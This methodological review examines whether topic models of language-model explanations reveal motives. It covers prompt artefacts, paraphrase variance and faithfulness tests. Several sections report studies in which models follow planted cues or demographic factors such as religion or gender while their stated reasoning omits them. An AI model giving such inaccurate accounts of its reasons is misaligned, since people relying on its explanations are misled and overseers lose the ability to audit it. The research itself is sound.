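Language models often restate a question before answering it, and Goli and Singh's table of top stems reflects this. GPT-4's context for each explanation consisted of the opening instruction, the agreement inserted in its name, and the question. Together these contain the stems "choos", "decis", "month", "option", "prefer", "receiv" and "wait". Every topic has six of these seven among its top 20.

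| Topic | Stems from the prompt | Other stems that may restate the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk and uncertainty | choos, month, option, prefer, receiv, wait | one, time |
| 2. Investment and opportunity cost | choos, month, option, prefer, receiv, wait | earlier, offer, one, time, two |
| 3. Urgent and immediate needs | choos, decis, month, option, receiv, wait | time |
| 4. Investment and opportunity cost | choos, decis, month, option, prefer, receiv | amount, one, time |

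The right-hand column is a matter of judgement, since "one" could come from "option one", "one month" or an unrelated phrase. "Wait" is also doubtful, because the prompt uses it only in "please wait for my prompt", and GPT-4 probably used it to refer to the delay. Still, about 30% of the stems in each list are no evidence about motives, and for topic 2 this could be true of as many as 11 of the 20 stems.

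Stems that are equally common in all four topics do little harm, but if one topic gives them a higher probability than the others do, LDA assigns restatements of the question to that topic. This is most likely to happen with topic 2, because "option" is first in its list. Suppose an explanation has 40 usable words, 10 of them in topic 2. If GPT-4 adds a ten-word restatement of the options and eight of those words go to topic 2, the topic's share rises from 25% to 36%. After the merger with topic 4, that rise would look like more talk of investment.

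Models also copy from examples. In *No Need for Explanations* (2025), models that saw sample explanations in the prompt wrote explanations closer to those samples than models that reasoned step by step without them. The scores for shared word pairs were 0.152 with samples and 0.086 without. A sample explanation that mentions risk could easily produce a risk topic.

Telling the model to avoid the prompt's words is a poor solution. *SHELF* (2026) describes a collection of documents that language models wrote on assigned subjects, in which the subject names from the prompt often reappeared. When the models were told to avoid those names, the share of assigned subjects that the documents covered fell by 11.7 percentage points (interval 3.4 to 19.5). Models told not to repeat the question might likewise leave out part of their reasoning, so removing the question's words afterwards is safer.

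### Attributes of the assigned role

A model that answers in a role relies heavily on the description of that role. Suchecki and Florès measured how much the attributes in their personas contributed to the answers. Personal values accounted for more than half of the attributes' total influence in Gemini 2.5 Flash and about seven tenths in GPT-5-mini, but only about a third in real people. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence. When Suchecki and Florès left the most influential attribute out of the prompt, the second-ranked one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions.

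They studied answers, but explanations have the same weakness. Suppose a persona says that a retiree values security, and the model explains that she would take the money now because she values security. A topic model will then find a security topic that is more common among personas with that attribute, which the researcher wrote into the prompt. With a different list of attributes, the same model might have given a different motive. (In product studies, simulated reasons can similarly repeat a product's selling points.)

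Even a very short role description can change a model's choice. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024, later revised with newer models), Mohammadi asked models to choose between a cheap, slow flight and an expensive, fast one. Google's Gemma 4 12B chose the cheap flight with a probability of 0.915, which fell to about one half after he added a sentence saying only that the respondent was a consumer. Goli and Singh gave GPT-4 an almost equally short role description, a survey participant paid in tokens, and we don't know how much it affected the model's choices and reasons.

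### What a condition implies

Changing one fact in a prompt can change what the model assumes about facts the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia showed this with the prices of 40 supermarket products in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023). They set each product at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price, and had GPT-4o mini fill in details that the price in an experiment shouldn't affect. At higher prices, the model filled in higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing brand, and a later expiry date.

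These associations are realistic, because in real shops a high price says something about the shop and its other products. But a researcher who varies a price wants to know what happens when only the price changes. If $Y$ is the purchase and $D$ the price, the two questions are different:

$$P(Y \mid do(D=d)) \neq P(Y \mid D=d)$$

The left side is the chance of a purchase when the researcher sets the price to $d$, and the right side is the chance when the price happens to be $d$. Models learn mostly from text about the second situation. Gui and Toubia also asked 991 Americans the purchase question, and they bought less as the price rose. GPT-4o mini's purchase rate first rose with the price and then fell, even excluding a price of zero.

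A long wait may work in the same way. The tokens prompt leaves out how likely the payment is to arrive in 37 months and what the tokens will buy by then. People who write about long waits often mention uncertainty, so GPT-4 may have learned to discuss risk more as the wait grows. One test, based on Gui and Toubia's method, is to have the model complete "The chance that this payment will arrive is __%" for each wait. If the percentage falls as the wait grows, the experiment has varied the risk along with the wait.

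Stating the missing facts in the prompt helps only up to a point. Gui and Toubia compared simulated purchases with those of real people whose characteristics they knew. When the prompt gave 14 demographic facts about each person, the predicted purchase probabilities were off by 0.225 on average. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut the error to 0.097, but adding more characteristics, for a total of 25, raised it to 0.20. Gui and Toubia suggest that models give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. For example, when they added a competitor's price for Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. In a topic study, each added fact could also become a topic.

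They therefore recommend telling the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt says that the price comes at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomization. This reduced the error for every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397.

The cost is that the model is no longer blind to the design. Researchers normally hide the design from participants so that they don't adjust their answers to what the study seems to want. There is a further cost for topic modelling, because the revised prompt asks the model to be an expert who predicts customers' behaviour instead of a customer. Its explanations would then be an expert's account of other people, and probably closer to a textbook. (Since the role and the information about randomization changed together, the comparison can't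 show how much of the improvement came from each.)

### Order, labels and layout

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, tested features of a prompt that shouldn't matter at all. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. Each comparison came in 32 versions, which combined:

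- letters or symbols as labels
- two orders of the labels
- two orders of the sets
- a question about the "closer" or the "farther" set
- a request for an answer with or without an explanation

Because Brucks and Toubia filled the sets at random, an unbiased model would pick each position half the time. GPT-4 picked the first position 63% of the time, and it preferred the label B to C. Asking for an explanation reduced GPT-4's preference for the first position from 68% to 58% but increased GPT-3's. Using symbols as labels weakened the effect of the labels but strengthened the effect of position, so no single format was neutral.

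Telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random barely reduced its preference for the first option, which it picked 64% of the time, compared with 65% when the prompt said that the researcher had chosen them. So the remedy that worked for prices doesn't work for position, perhaps because a preference for the first option isn't an inference about missing facts. Taking the majority answer across all 32 versions removed the bias.

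The order of the options can affect the reasons a model gives as well as its choices. If GPT-4 leans towards the first option, it may write about urgent needs when the early payment is listed first and about investment returns when the later payment is listed first. Goli and Singh shuffled the options, which should largely cancel out this effect in their averages, but they don't report the topic shares for each order.

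The order of the answer categories matters too. In *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), reversing the order changed the sign of the simulated gap between age groups in one of three models, though the paper treats this as a diagnostic, not a precise estimate. Cai and colleagues varied the order of whole questions. They measured how much more a nearby housing project reduced support among owners than among renters. The difference was 0.24 points for Qwen 2.5 14B, but it shifted by 0.37 points depending on whether the nearby or the distant project came first. Among 843 people, the shift was 0.04 points and not clearly different from zero.

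Some effects come from details of the prompt that a reader would hardly notice. In Mohammadi's flight question, five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheap flight from 0.915 to 0.593, and four invisible characters raised another model's, Muse Glimmer's, from 0.438 to 0.531. Asking the same question again can't reveal these effects, because every run of an unchanged prompt draws from the same distribution. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that answers to questions from the World Values Survey sometimes changed with the capitalisation of "God" or the spelling of "organisation".

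The request for reasons is also part of the prompt, and its wording and position can affect what explanations mention. *LEX-EC* (2026) studied models that judged people's personalities from text. With a basic request for an explanation, 50% of 226 explanations relied on language use, compared with 68% when the request emphasized language. Cai and colleagues found that Phi-4 mentioned uncertainty 27 percentage points more often when it explained before choosing than when it chose first.

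### Translation and the word "chip"

The stray stem "chip" in the risk topic is probably a back-translation of "token", although this is an inference from the published word list. The French *jeton* and the Spanish *ficha* can each mean a token or a casino chip, so GPT may have produced "chips" when it translated explanations back into English. The stopword list would then have removed "token" but not "chip".

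Word choice alone can change a topic share. Two explanations that say the same thing might each have 10 words about risk and 30 about other things. The first also uses "token" three times, which the stopword list removes, while the second uses "chip" three times, which LDA assigns to the risk topic. The risk share is then 10/40, or 25%, in the first and 13/43, or about 30%, in the second.

The second share is about a fifth higher, and Goli and Singh also found a gap of about a fifth of the average share between weak- and strong-reference languages. "Chip" is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since it would have to appear in nearly all the weak-reference languages and almost none of the others. The word could also hide part of the gap, because French and Spanish are both strong-reference languages, and extra "chips" there would raise the risk share in the group where it was lower.

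Translation into each language could also create artefacts. If GPT translated "tokens" with a word that suggests gambling, the explanations in that language might really have discussed risk more, but because of that word rather than the grammar. Removing "chip" from the English texts wouldn't correct that.

### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, compared the effects of wording with an effect that researchers want to measure. They gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models under five personas. They also wrote five equivalent versions each of the persona's description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the answers. For each item, they calculated

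$$\text{artefact share} = \frac{\sum_k R_k^2}{\sum_k R_k^2 + R_{\text{persona}}^2}$$

where $R_k^2$ is the fraction of the variation in answers that component $k$ explains, and the sum covers the four components that shouldn't matter. If those four together explain 20% of the variation and the choice of persona explains 15%, the artefact share is 57%.

The artefact share exceeded 50% for many items, and for some items even in the largest models (14 billion parameters). In most models, changing the instruction or the answer symbols had a larger effect than rewording the persona or the item. Larger models may do better. A researcher could apply the same calculation to topic shares, replacing the persona with the wait.

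Some results hold under most changes in wording. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh simulated answers to three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, using six models and 600 combinations of design choices. On gun control, question framing explained 16% of the variance and the choice of model explained 6.5%. The model mattered most on the other two questions. The difference between the parties still had the same direction in 95% of combinations for two questions and in 83% for the third.

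Researchers who use only one wording can't tell which of these situations applies. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, wrote 50 paraphrases of a message about buying sneakers, split them into two halves and tested whether simulated shoppers preferred one half. Both halves describe the same product, so a test at the 5% level should find a difference about 5% of the time. In some settings, standard tests found a difference more than 80% of the time. These tests assume that the shoppers' responses are independent, but a paraphrase tends to shift many of them in the same direction.

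More runs don't solve this. Suppose the risk share rises between a short and a long wait, and the size of the rise varies between wordings with a standard deviation of $\sigma_u$ and between pairs of runs with one of $\sigma_e$. With $M$ wordings and $R$ pairs of runs for each, the variance of the average rise is

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{MR}$$

Suppose $\sigma_u$ is 5 percentage points and $\sigma_e$ is 20. With 100 pairs of runs of one wording, the standard error is 5.4 points, and more runs cannot bring it below 5. With 20 wordings and five pairs of runs for each, the standard error is 2.3 points for the same number of runs. Goli and Singh used one English wording, or a translation of it, for all 13,860 explanations.

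Helm and Priebe propose a test that treats each wording as one observation. For topic shares, it would work as follows:

1. For each wording, calculate the difference in average risk share between the long and the short wait.
2. Average these differences.
3. Reverse the sign of each difference at random, recalculate the average, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the fraction of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

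Five wordings give 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest exact p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. The test therefore needs at least six wordings to reach the 5% level.

### Checks for prompt artefacts

Consider again the finding that GPT-4's explanations contained more about risk as the wait grew. A researcher could test it in seven ways, each with a possible result that would count against the topic:

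1. Remove the prompt's words and fit the topics again. This includes synonyms and every translation of "token". It counts against the risk topic if the topic falls apart or stops growing with the wait. BERTopic clusters whole texts, so there the researcher should cut the sentences that restate the question before embedding. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), a study of simulated consumers, removed conversational phrases at that stage.

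2. Paraphrase the prompt. It counts against the topic if the increase appears under only a few wordings, or if Helm and Priebe's test can't distinguish it from zero. Stable choices are not enough, because wording can affect one feature of the output much more than another. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, the prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality, far more than it did for how much the models produced.

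3. Add an irrelevant attribute as a placebo. The prompt could say, at random, that the tokens are blue or green. If the risk share differs as much between colours as between waits, the effect of the wait is no larger than that of an arbitrary detail. A new topic about colour would show that the model discusses whatever the prompt mentions.

4. Fit topics to the prompts alone. It counts against a topic if it already appears there and varies with the conditions. Goli and Singh's English questions differ only in their numbers, which the cleaning removes, so all 63 become the same bag of words. Copying from the question therefore can't explain why risk grew with the wait, although association still could. For the languages, the researcher should translate the prompts back into English and apply the fitted topic model to them. If the weak-reference prompts already have a higher risk share, translation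 may explain the language gap.

5. Use a second translator. Goli and Singh themselves suggest Google Translate as a robustness check. It counts against the language difference if it shrinks or reverses. The second service should translate both the questions and the explanations, because either step can introduce words like "chip".

6. Change the random seed. It counts against the topic if other starting points for the topic model give no matching topic, or give one that doesn't grow with the wait. A fresh set of explanations from the same prompts should also show the increase.

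7. Change the model. It counts against the topic if only one model shows the increase. Helm and Priebe found that even the direction of an effect could differ between models from the same family. The researcher should fit one topic model to all the explanations together, as *Beyond Accuracy* did, because separate fits produce different topics whose shares aren't comparable.

The easiest checks are removing the prompt's words, changing the topic model's starting point and retranslating the explanations, because they can all use Goli and Singh's existing texts. Paraphrases and placebos require new runs, but only for a short and a long wait in one or two languages.

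### Why a stable topic may not matter to people

A topic that passes all seven checks is a stable feature of what language models write about a question. Different models may produce it because they were trained on much the same text, including economics textbooks. Changing the wording, translator or random seed does not remove that shared source. The topic may also not have influenced the models' choices, since the reasons a model states can differ from what produced its answer.

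A topic that fails a check may still reflect a real factor in people's decisions. For example, people may well worry about whether a distant payment will arrive, even if GPT-4 mentioned risk only because of how the prompt described the tokens.

A stable result can still be wrong about people. Among Crainic and colleagues' simulated voters, the gap between the parties had the same direction under most combinations of prompt and model, but on the well-posed questions it was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as among the real respondents.

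## Whether the stated reasons produced the answers

GPT-4 wrote more about risk when the wait was longer. Its explanations can't show whether risk made it take the early payment, because a model can write about risk and choose for another reason.

Reasoning text is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as the prompt affecting the answer through the reasoning text. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt can also affect the answer directly, and the text may look just as convincing. Researchers can't observe faithfulness, so they have nothing to calibrate a test against, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that existing tests measure different things under the same name. Some researchers plant a possible cause in the prompt and check whether the explanation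 mentions it, while others change the reasoning text and check whether the answer changes.

### Planting a cue

The largest recent test of the first kind, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Gema and colleagues asked the models about contested issues, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Most prompts also contained a cue about the user's leanings. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. It came either in the user's message or from a tool, a program the model can call to fetch information. They counted an answer only if the same model had taken no firm position without the cue.

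Between 43% and 58% of the answers took the user's side, depending on the form and source of the cue. The next question was how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the cue and $V$ is the share of those whose reasoning says so, the share of all answers that follow it silently is

$$F(1-V)$$

With $F$ at 50% and $V$ at 60%, for example, a fifth of all answers follow the cue without any record of it.

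All 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when the cue came from a tool. The drop for tool cues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. This matters for synthetic respondents because a persona often affects answers through what its details imply. A model playing a 68-year-old from a Polish village may infer that the person is conservative and answer accordingly, without writing down that inference.

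Telling models to name the source of every relevant piece of information was not a reliable remedy. It narrowed the gap in silent following between the two sources for seven models and widened it for four. In the Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because the models silently followed cues in the user's message more often.

These rates are approximate. Some answers would have taken the user's side by chance, and for those answers an explanation that leaves out the cue is accurate. The rates also depend on the judge, since a second language model that scored the same texts found more stated decisions for all 15 models.

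Earlier tests mostly used hints about the right answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could follow such hints but give other reasons for their answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to the summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models mentioned the hints in less than 20% of the cases where they used them.

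A planted hint is artificial, and a topic study is more likely to involve ordinary details that nobody suspects. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for such details in decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions. A language model read a sample of the applications and proposed factors that might matter. For each factor, the researchers created two versions of every application, differing only in that factor, and compared how seven models decided on each version. They called a factor unverbalized if it shifted a model's decisions but the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

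Every model tested had at least one unverbalized factor. The shifts were small, usually 2 to 6 percentage points. Gender and ethnicity appeared as factors in all three tasks. Training a model to reason didn't seem to reduce the number of unverbalized factors. On the loan task, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many as a related model without that training.

### What an unmentioned cause does to a topic analysis

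Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. Each version of an application got only one answer, so some of those changes were probably sampling noise, and the 12.4% figure doesn't show exactly how often Claude left out religion when religion was the cause. In the example that Arcuschin and colleagues print, Claude discusses the same debt-to-income ratio in both explanations, but treats it as a decisive problem in one and as acceptable given the applicant's good credit in the other.

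A topic model fitted to these explanations would find little about religion and a lot about debt, and might even make debt look like the cause. Suppose a model rejects 30% of applicants in one group and 33.7% in another, and the difference is due only to religion. Suppose also that the explanations it then writes mention heavy debt in 90% of rejections and 20% of approvals. Heavy debt will then appear in 41% of the explanations for the first group and about 43.6% of those for the second. Within each group, it will also appear more often in rejections than in approvals. Mentions of debt will therefore be associated with both group and rejection, the two links in a mediation analysis. The analysis would attribute more than 40% of the gap to concern about debt, which by assumption caused none of it.

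Neither more texts nor a better topic model would correct this, because most of the texts don't mention the true cause. The prompt checks don't help either. The debt topic would still appear with paraphrases, new random seeds and probably a different model, because debt is a sensible thing to mention in any loan decision.

Comparing models by their topics can mislead in a similar way. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in only 6%. A topic model would find a race topic in Grok's explanations and hardly any in GPT-4.1's, yet GPT-4.1's admissions decisions also shifted with race. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes mentioned demographic details only to call them irrelevant.

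The study closest in design to Goli and Singh's is a conjoint study of hotel recommendations. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had 12 models, from small open ones to Claude Fable 5, choose among five invented hotels and give a reason. They randomly varied seven attributes and each hotel's place in the list, so they could measure how much each attribute affected the choices and compare this with how often the models mentioned it in their reasons.

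Within each model, attributes with more influence on the answers were generally mentioned more often in the reasons, with rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.85. Guest rating and price had by far the largest effects. Position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the total influence but appeared in at most 0.7% of any model's reasons. The number of reviews accounted for 9.4% and also rarely appeared. Chain membership accounted for only 2.0% but appeared in 55% of one model's reasons, though this comparison is loose because the 2.0% is an average over all the models. A topic analysis of these reasons would have found the two main causes, missed the effect of list position and overstated the effect of chain membership.

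The models chose before they gave their reasons. Reversing the order changed the measured effects by at most 0.8 percentage points, but the correlations above come from the version in which the choice came first.

### Evidence that explanations carry information

These correlations could be positive even if the models' explanations revealed nothing about how the models chose. Anyone asked why a travel assistant recommended a hotel would guess rating and price. A better test is whether an observer learns something from a model's explanation that they would not have sensibly guessed.

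Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar question that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

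$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 76% of the time with them, the score is 0.06/0.30, or 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger, so the models' own explanations contained some information that the other models' explanations lacked.

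This is evidence in favour of reading explanations, but even the best ones left almost two thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma about a car, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. A topic model would have assigned the first explanation to a topic about inaction, although the second choice suggests that gender decided both.

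Researchers could run this test on the tokens study by giving another model one of GPT-4's explanations for a 24-month gap and asking it to predict the choice for a 36-month gap. If explanations about risk didn't improve the predictions, a risk topic would be a poor account of the choices.

### People's reports are also unreliable

A 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, cited in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, gives evidence that people misreport their reasons. In one study they describe, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. The hotel models similarly left position out of their stated reasons.

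People also mention considerations that have little effect on their choices. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compares the features that participants called important with those that best explained their choices. Participants who relied on very few features still reported relatively more features as relevant.

A gap between stated reasons and answers may come partly from how researchers measure it. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people's stated priorities for AI responses had almost no relation to their choices when the researchers measured the priorities by features of the text, but the relation was positive when they used other participants' impressions of the responses. Counting keywords in a model's reasons could similarly make the reasons look less faithful than they are.

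A defender of the topic method can therefore reply that models are no worse than the usual source of such ideas, and that a hypothesis can be worth testing even if its source is unreliable. An experiment on savers can test the idea equally well whether risk influenced GPT-4's answers or GPT-4 merely repeated what people tend to write about long waits.

This is a good reply when the reasons are used only to suggest tests, but it doesn't cover claims about why the model answered as it did. Goli and Singh conclude that the difference in patience between languages might be due mainly to attitudes to risk. That conclusion requires risk to have influenced the choices, which the explanations alone can't establish. A company that reads a model's reasons to find out why it recommends a competitor's hotel has the same problem.

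The reply also applies only to stated reasons that did not produce the answers. If no explanation mentions a cause, the method cannot suggest it as a hypothesis. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to find hidden factors, since models may leave out the same factors that researchers have overlooked.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* points out that researchers have spent years learning when people's answers are likely to be inaccurate and how to detect it. They would need to develop separate methods for models, whose explanations can fail in other ways. But models allow experiments that would be impossible with people.

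### Changing the reasoning text

Researchers can easily edit a model's reasoning text and have the model answer again, which they can't do with a person's deliberation. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, removed steps or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same however the text is edited, the text probably didn't produce it.

A newer version leaves the words alone and resamples what follows them. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped small Qwen3 models after each step of their reasoning and had them finish 50 times from that point. The importance of a step $a$ after the text $s$ is how much it changes the chance of reaching the original answer:

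$$A(s,a) = P(\text{same answer} \mid s, a) - P(\text{same answer} \mid s)$$

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, and the two remarks looked equally important. The first did not change the chance that the model would reach its final answer, but the second, which led it to a sign error, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

Steps that changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points were rare, making up about 2% of the steps in the smallest model's solutions to mathematics problems. Language models that read the reasoning were poor at finding these steps, and remained poor after special training when the final answer was correct. Topic modelling also uses only the text, so most of the words behind a large topic share may have made no difference to the answer.

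Du and colleagues also combined this method with a planted cue. They gave one model 100 accounts of moral conflicts in which most readers had blamed the author, and suggested that the author was not in the wrong. The model said the author was not in the wrong 95% of the time with the cue, compared with 37% without it. The share of responses with at least one step that mattered fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. In most cases the cue had effectively settled the answer before the reasoning began, so an explanation that mentioned the cue could pass the first kind of test even though none of its steps made a difference.

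A low score doesn't prove that a step was unnecessary. If a model is almost certain to write a step, or something equivalent, the step's appearance doesn't change the expected answer, but removing it still could. For example, if GPT-4 nearly always mentioned risk when the wait was long, resampling might show no effect of risk even if risk decided every choice.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that even removing a comma from the input can change the output. Tests that edit the input therefore need a control edit and repeated runs. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) included such a control. Small open models chose among several candidates with short profiles and named a fact that was missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi then added either a sentence supplying that fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length,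 and asked again.

With three models and four candidates per question, adding the supposedly missing fact to the rejected candidate's profile moved the choice to that candidate more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two additions had this effect, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence (95% interval 1.5 to 8.3). The result didn't clearly repeat with three other models, or with six candidates. A more robust finding was that an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than to one the model hadn't mentioned. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, some of that effect would have looked like evidence for the stated reason. About a third of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

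Goli and Singh's procedure would make such an experiment simple, because a researcher could edit the saved explanation before sending the second query for the choice:

1. Select explanations that give risk as a reason against waiting.
2. Prepare three versions of each: the original, one without the sentences about risk, and one without other sentences of similar length.
3. Request a choice after each version, several times.
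4. Compare how often the model chooses to wait.

If removing the risk sentences makes the model choose the later payment more often than removing the control sentences does, the written argument about risk affects its choice. With 400 choices per version, about 35% of them for the later payment, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an effect of ten points.

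This would remove the main weakness of the mediation analysis. Because the researcher decides which texts contain the risk sentences, a prior leaning towards the early payment can't produce both the sentences and the choice. But the result would apply only to choices made after an explanation. A model that always reasons before it answers might also write new reasoning after the edited explanation that reintroduces the risk argument.

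### Reading the model's internal features

Instead of reading the text, researchers can examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the words. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a result by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used probes to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a language model that read the full reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) follows the activations for each word of the reasoning through the model's layers and translates them into words. It then trains a classifier to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

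A probe can only look for something the researcher has already thought of. *This human study did not involve human subjects* suggests sparse autoencoders for finding considerations nobody has named. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations $h$ as a longer list of features $f$, most of them zero for any given text:

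$$f = \max(0,\ Wh + b), \qquad \hat h = Uf + c$$

In a common version, training minimizes

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term makes the features reproduce the original activations, and the second penalizes activating many features at once. Each feature then tends to respond to one recognizable concept, such as uncertainty about a payment.

To check the risk topic, a researcher would need an open-weight model, because GPT-4's activations are not public. The researcher would first find features that respond to text about uncertain payments and check whether they become more active as the wait grows, even before the model writes anything. The researcher would then suppress those features and check whether the model chooses to wait more often than it does when unrelated features of similar strength are suppressed. If suppression changes choices that the model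 explained only by urgent needs, risk was an unmentioned cause. If it changes nothing, the model may have written about risk without relying on it, or the researcher may have picked the wrong features.

Researchers usually label these features by reading the texts that activate each one most. This leaves the same room for error as naming a topic from its top 20 words. A feature's activation is also only known to correlate with the answer until someone changes the activation and the answer changes too.

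*This human study did not involve human subjects* proposes a use closer to Goli and Singh's aim. Researchers would fine-tune a model on records of human behaviour, then look at which features respond to the material participants saw. Those features could suggest what people were reacting to, including considerations that neither the people nor the model had put into words.

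## Whether people give the same reasons

A theme in a model's explanations can be worth testing even if it didn't influence the model's answer, as long as it matters to people. Goli and Singh had no human explanations to compare with GPT-4's. Researchers have since made this comparison for logos, bank runs, sunscreen and cities. They find that models often mention the same subjects as people but are much worse at showing which person has which reason.

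### Matching answers with different reasons

In *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*, Yi-Lin Tsai and Yung-Hsiu Lai repeated six published experiments on visual marketing with synthetic respondents. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5.4-mini, and gave each model its input either as plain text or as JSON, a format that labels every item, which made four configurations. Each respondent had an age, a gender and a location, saw an image, rated it and then explained the ratings. Tsai and Lai grouped the explanations with BERTopic. They name only two earlier studies that come close to combining answers and topics in this way, one by Goli and Singh and one by Arora, Chakraborty and Nishimura (2025) that deals with in-depth interviews.

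The models recognised the relevant features every time. They rated angular logos as more angular, for example, and strong colours as stronger. Yet no configuration reproduced more than two of the six findings, where reproducing a finding means showing a statistically significant effect in the same direction. These are the results for plain text:

| Finding in people | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
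|---|---|---|
| A logo that shows what the company sells seems more authentic | Same | No clear effect |
| People picture distant events in weaker colours | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| A round logo makes a sofa seem more comfortable | Opposite | Same |
| An angular logo makes a sofa seem more durable | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| An asymmetrical logo seems more exciting | No clear effect | No clear effect |
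| A laptop in a stronger colour looks bigger | No clear effect | Same |
| An unstable-looking logo makes safety products seem more useful | No clear effect | No clear effect |

(The two sofa findings come from one experiment.)

GPT-4o-mini, like people, rated more descriptive logos as more authentic, giving them an average of 6.42 on a nine-point scale and less descriptive logos 6.20. The type of logo explained 8.2% of the variation in its ratings, compared with 9.1% in people's. The original study found that descriptive logos seem more authentic to people because they are easier to process, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings showed no such link. It didn't rate the descriptive logos as clearly easier to process, and the estimated effect through ease of processing was −0.05 (95% interval −0.13 to 0.02). Its explanations instead connected authenticity with "professionalism", in the sense of a polished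 design. A researcher who relied on this topic would test whether people care about polish and might never consider ease of processing.

The contrast is tentative, however. When GPT-4o-mini received the same questions as JSON, ease of processing did mediate part of the effect, and words for it appeared in the largest topics. If the input format can change which reason seems to explain an answer, results from one configuration are weak evidence for either reason.

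In the sofa experiment, GPT-4o-mini differed from people in both its answer and its reason. People associate round logos with softness, and softness with comfort. GPT-4o-mini rated the sofa as more comfortable with an angular logo, 6.83 against 6.51, because it would give "better support". Support is a sensible thing to want from a sofa, so a reader could not tell from the explanation that people had judged the other way. With JSON, the reversal was too small to be statistically significant. GPT-5.4-mini gave the round logo the higher rating, 5.31 against 5.00, and wrote about softness. Its softness ratings also accounted for the difference in comfort, as people's had.

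Other explanations lacked the association that people make. When the models chose pictures of near and distant events, they discussed colour as a matter of taste and didn't connect it with time. GPT-5.4-mini judged the laptop in the stronger colour to be bigger, as people did, but didn't explain this by the colour drawing more attention, as the original study had.

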